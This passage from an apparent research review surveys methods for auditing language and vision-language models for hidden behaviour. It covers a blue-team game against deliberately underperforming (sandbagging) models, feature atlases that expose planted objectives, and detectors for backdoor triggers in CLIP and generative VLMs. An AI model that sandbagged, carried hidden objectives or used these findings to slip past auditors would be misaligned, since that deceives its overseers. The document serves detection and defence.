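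With 160 person-hours for reading transcripts, prompting and probing, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It identified one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

The white-box evidence was better than the black-box evidence, but not good enough to rely on. Linear probes for deception correctly flagged one of the underperforming models on many tests. But harmless habits such as double negatives also triggered the probes, and the blue team could not reliably tell the false alarms from the real ones. Transcripts didn't help because the underperforming models answered much like a model that really was weaker.

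Training worked best, and a single correct demonstration from the same test was enough to restore both underperforming models to full performance. Some honest models improved too, so an auditor can't tell from an improvement whether a model was hiding an ability. This may not matter much if the auditor only wants to know what the model can do, since the test score after training measures that. Demonstrations from other tests didn't help, so the auditor must already know which ability to look for.

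The game had one blue team and only ten models, including a practice round. Password-locked models may also be easier to restore than a model that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to. Training doesn't fit neatly into either approach, because it requires far more access than a chat window but doesn't require interpreting activations.

### Feature atlases

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to make planted behaviour stand out by first removing what is normal. They train one sparse dictionary on four language models together, so that each feature has the same meaning in all four. For a new model with activation $h$, they fit only a linear map $D$ from the dictionary's feature activations $z$, and keep what the map can't rebuild:

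$$r = h - Dz$$

They then train a small SAE on this residual $r$. The residual contains little of the features that all the models share, so the small SAE has more capacity to represent what is specific to the new model.

The tests used versions of Mistral and Qwen with planted objectives, such as promoting a made-up dessert brand. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best matching feature ranked 12th with an ordinary SAE and ninth with a dictionary trained on two models at once. Suppressing the six top-ranked directions reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none, though Wu and Che note that this can make answers generic.

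Wu and Che had to know the objective beforehand, because they ranked features by how much more active the features were on transcripts showing the objective than on control transcripts. The models also pursued the objective in every answer to the test prompts, so anyone who read those answers would have noticed the dessert. The method looks more useful for locating a known behaviour inside a model than for discovering an unknown one. It would also miss a fault that all four reference models share, because the fault would count as normal under the common dictionary.

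### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* describes a test on natural behaviours, and its results are much less encouraging for white-box tools. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short program containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 answers, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, it made the mistake only once in 30 answers, so the original names had caused the error.

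An investigator agent found thousands of such behaviours, mostly in answers to real users' prompts, and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. A second agent then read the original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, and had to predict whether the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by at most 15.

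Some versions of this second agent could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. None of these versions did better than the agent that only read the conversation. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. For the natural-language autoencoder, an explicit causal statement appeared for only 0.6% of the true claims. This is less of a problem with planted behaviours. If a model has a secret word, its activations may contain a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, and the auditor can look for that concept. By contrast, the names `max` and `min` were already in the prompt, so finding them in the activations gave the auditor no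 new information.

The test is biased towards black-box methods because it included only behaviours that a prompt edit can explain. It also excluded steering and ablation, which would have come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. All three tools read activations, so the finding doesn't contradict the benefit of gradients in Pando. Even so, the investigations support black-box work, since each cost about one or two dollars and ended with a cause that someone had checked. The prompts were all text, but Gemma-3-27B also accepts images, so the same method could in principle use image edits.

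### Backdoors in vision-language models

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, which makes black-box testing very difficult. One common test trigger is a 16-by-16-pixel patch. With three colour channels and 256 levels in each, there are about $10^{1850}$ possible patches. Trying patches at random would be hopeless even if an inexact match could set off the backdoor.

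Detectors therefore use access that a black-box tester lacks. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) looks for the training images that carry a trigger. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs possible triggers from a finished CLIP classifier. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how a suspect generative model and a clean one attend to the same pictures.

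| Method | What the auditor needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood density | The training data and a CLIP model trained on it | AUC of 0.97–1.00 with one encoder, 0.71–0.99 with another |
| CLIP-Inspector | The weights, about 1,000 unlabelled images and a list of possible target classes | 47 of 50 models classified correctly |
| EntropyScan | The weights, a clean model with the same architecture and a small set of clean images | F1 of 0.985, AUC of 0.966 |

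### Density in CLIP's embedding space

Poisoned images all share the trigger, so a CLIP model trained on them places them close together and far from ordinary images. They are also rare, since an attack can succeed when only 0.01% of the training data is poisoned. At that rate, a random batch of 1,024 images that contains one poisoned image has only about a 10% chance of containing another, so the poisoned image's nearest neighbours in the batch are usually distant, ordinary images.

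Huang and colleagues measure this with several standard methods for finding outliers. In one of them, $d_k(q)$ is the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and the score compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour $o$:

$$\mathrm{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\, \in\, N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

If an image's 16th neighbour is 0.9 away and each of its neighbours has its own 16th neighbour 0.5 away, the score is 1.8. An image in an evenly crowded region scores about 1.

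With a ResNet-50 encoder, this score separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly for every attack tested. It was less reliable with ViT-B/16, where the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. The lowest AUC may matter less because it came from an attack that worked only 19% of the time. But the AUC was only 0.88 for another attack that worked 96% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 to clean the data, then training any encoder on what is left.

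Even a detector with an excellent AUC produces many false alarms when poisoned images are so rare. The researchers' copy of the dataset had 2.3 million image-text pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% means about 230 poisoned pairs. They removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores, or about 230,000, nearly all of them harmless. This loss was acceptable because, after retraining on the remaining data, most of the triggers worked less than 1% of the time and the model's ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

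The search also found a possible trigger that nobody had planted. The top-scoring images in the original dataset included many similar pictures with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, which appeared 798 times. The researchers suspected that the picture had become an accidental trigger, and used optimisation to recover a trigger pattern from their own model and from a public one trained on a larger dataset. When pasted onto other photographs, the patterns changed the classification 92% and 99% of the time, respectively.

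An optimiser can sometimes find a pattern that fools a clean model too, so those percentages alone don't prove that the cake picture was responsible. But the repeated images in the training data and the recovered patterns both suggest that it was. Examining the model's internal vectors revealed a fault that nobody had planted and that testers were unlikely to look for.

### Reconstructing a trigger

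Many organisations have only the finished model. CLIP-Inspector addresses the case where an outside company adapts CLIP to a customer's classes and returns the weights. The company leaves both encoders unchanged and trains only a small network that adjusts the text prompt for each image. An auditor who inspected only the image encoder would miss a backdoor in this network.

For each possible target class $c$, Jindal and colleagues search for one faint pattern $\delta$ that pushes all kinds of unrelated images into that class. With $\ell_c$ for the model's score for class $c$, they minimise

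$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \Big[\ell_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c' \neq c} \ell_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]$$

over a set of images $\mathcal{D}$, and limit the change to any pixel to 4 levels out of 255. In a clean model, such a faint pattern seldom works. If one class is much easier to reach than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor leading to it. The method combines the pattern's success rate and final loss into a score for each class, and raises an alarm if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the average class.

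The researchers tested 40 models with backdoors and 10 clean ones. The method flagged 38 of the 40 and wrongly flagged one of the 10. Its overall accuracy was 94%, compared with 80% for flagging every model. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on this imbalance between backdoored and clean models, was 0.973. Two earlier methods adapted to the same task had AUCs of 0.687 and 0.495. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 45%.

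The threshold also has to be chosen carefully. If the scores of 50 classes in a clean model were normally distributed, the highest would exceed two standard deviations about two-thirds of the time. The scores evidently were not distributed this way in these tests, but they might be on another dataset. Jindal and colleagues recommend using known clean and backdoored models to set the threshold where possible. All three errors came from datasets whose classes CLIP distinguishes poorly.

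The reconstructed patterns also helped repair the models. When the researchers trained the models to give the right labels despite the patterns, the success rate of the *original* triggers fell from 84% to 6% on average, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. This is good evidence that the search found something close to the real backdoor. However, the list of possible classes included the true target in all the tests. An auditor would have no such list for a generative VLM, because it can produce any sentence.

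### Attention entropy

EntropyScan is a method for generative VLMs that doesn't try to find the trigger. Ge and colleagues observed that a backdoor changes how the language model distributes its attention over a picture, even when the picture is clean. The change was largest in the first layer. They take the attention from the last token to each image token there, rescale it so that the shares $p_j$ add up to 1, and compute the *Tsallis entropy*

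$$H_q = \frac{1}{q-1}\Big(1 - \sum_j p_j^{\,q}\Big)$$

which is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. With $q = 2$ and four image tokens, equal attention gives 0.75, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.48.

The method averages this value over attention heads and generated tokens, then repeats the measurement on the official clean model. For each picture, it calculates how far each model's value lies from the clean model's typical value. It flags the tested model if these deviations separate the two models with an AUC of at least 0.8. The tests covered two older VLMs, LLaVA and Otter, and three kinds of attack. A scan took about four seconds.

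The clean reference model that the method needs is usually available, because most people who adapt an open VLM start from a public release. But harmless training can also change attention. A model that a hospital has adapted to X-rays might attend to images quite differently from the original, so an auditor should first try the method on harmless models with similar adaptations. An alarm also doesn't identify the trigger or the behaviour, so it leaves the auditor with nothing to test.

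### From text to images

The black-box tools that did best on text models worked partly because a language model can write its own inputs. For example, the model that favoured Anthropic researchers revealed its trigger when it had to write a user's message. A VLM that produces only text can't draw a picture that sets off a hidden behaviour. It could describe one if it can put the trigger into words, but a pattern of faint pixels has no obvious description. Scaffolded prompting would probably still find a VLM's flattery or political bias, and the automated searches for visual failures could find behaviours that common objects set off. The AuditBench results provide little evidence about triggers that no ordinary photograph contains.

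White-box access may be more useful with images than with text. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an auditor can use gradients to search directly for an input that produces a suspected behaviour, as CLIP-Inspector does. The same search is harder in text because words can't change gradually. This advantage may not extend to sparse features. None of the three backdoor detectors uses an SAE, and SAEs were among the weaker tools in both AuditBench and Pando.

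Planted behaviours are also easy for detectors to find, because a backdoor needs a strong link between one trigger and one result, and detectors look for traces of that link. By contrast, the melanoma classifier's response to red came from ordinary training on ordinary photographs. There was no clean version for comparison, and the response affected predictions by degrees. Natural faults can sometimes look like backdoors, as the birthday cake did, but that fault came from hundreds of nearly identical pictures with the same caption.

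A fairer comparison for VLMs would include natural failures whose causes researchers have already confirmed by editing images. An auditor could look at a photograph of a dog, the model's answer and a proposed edit, such as removing the leash, and predict whether the answer would change. If SAE features or gradients improved those predictions, that would be better evidence for white-box auditing than finding another planted trigger, because the model would have learned the cause without anyone planting it.
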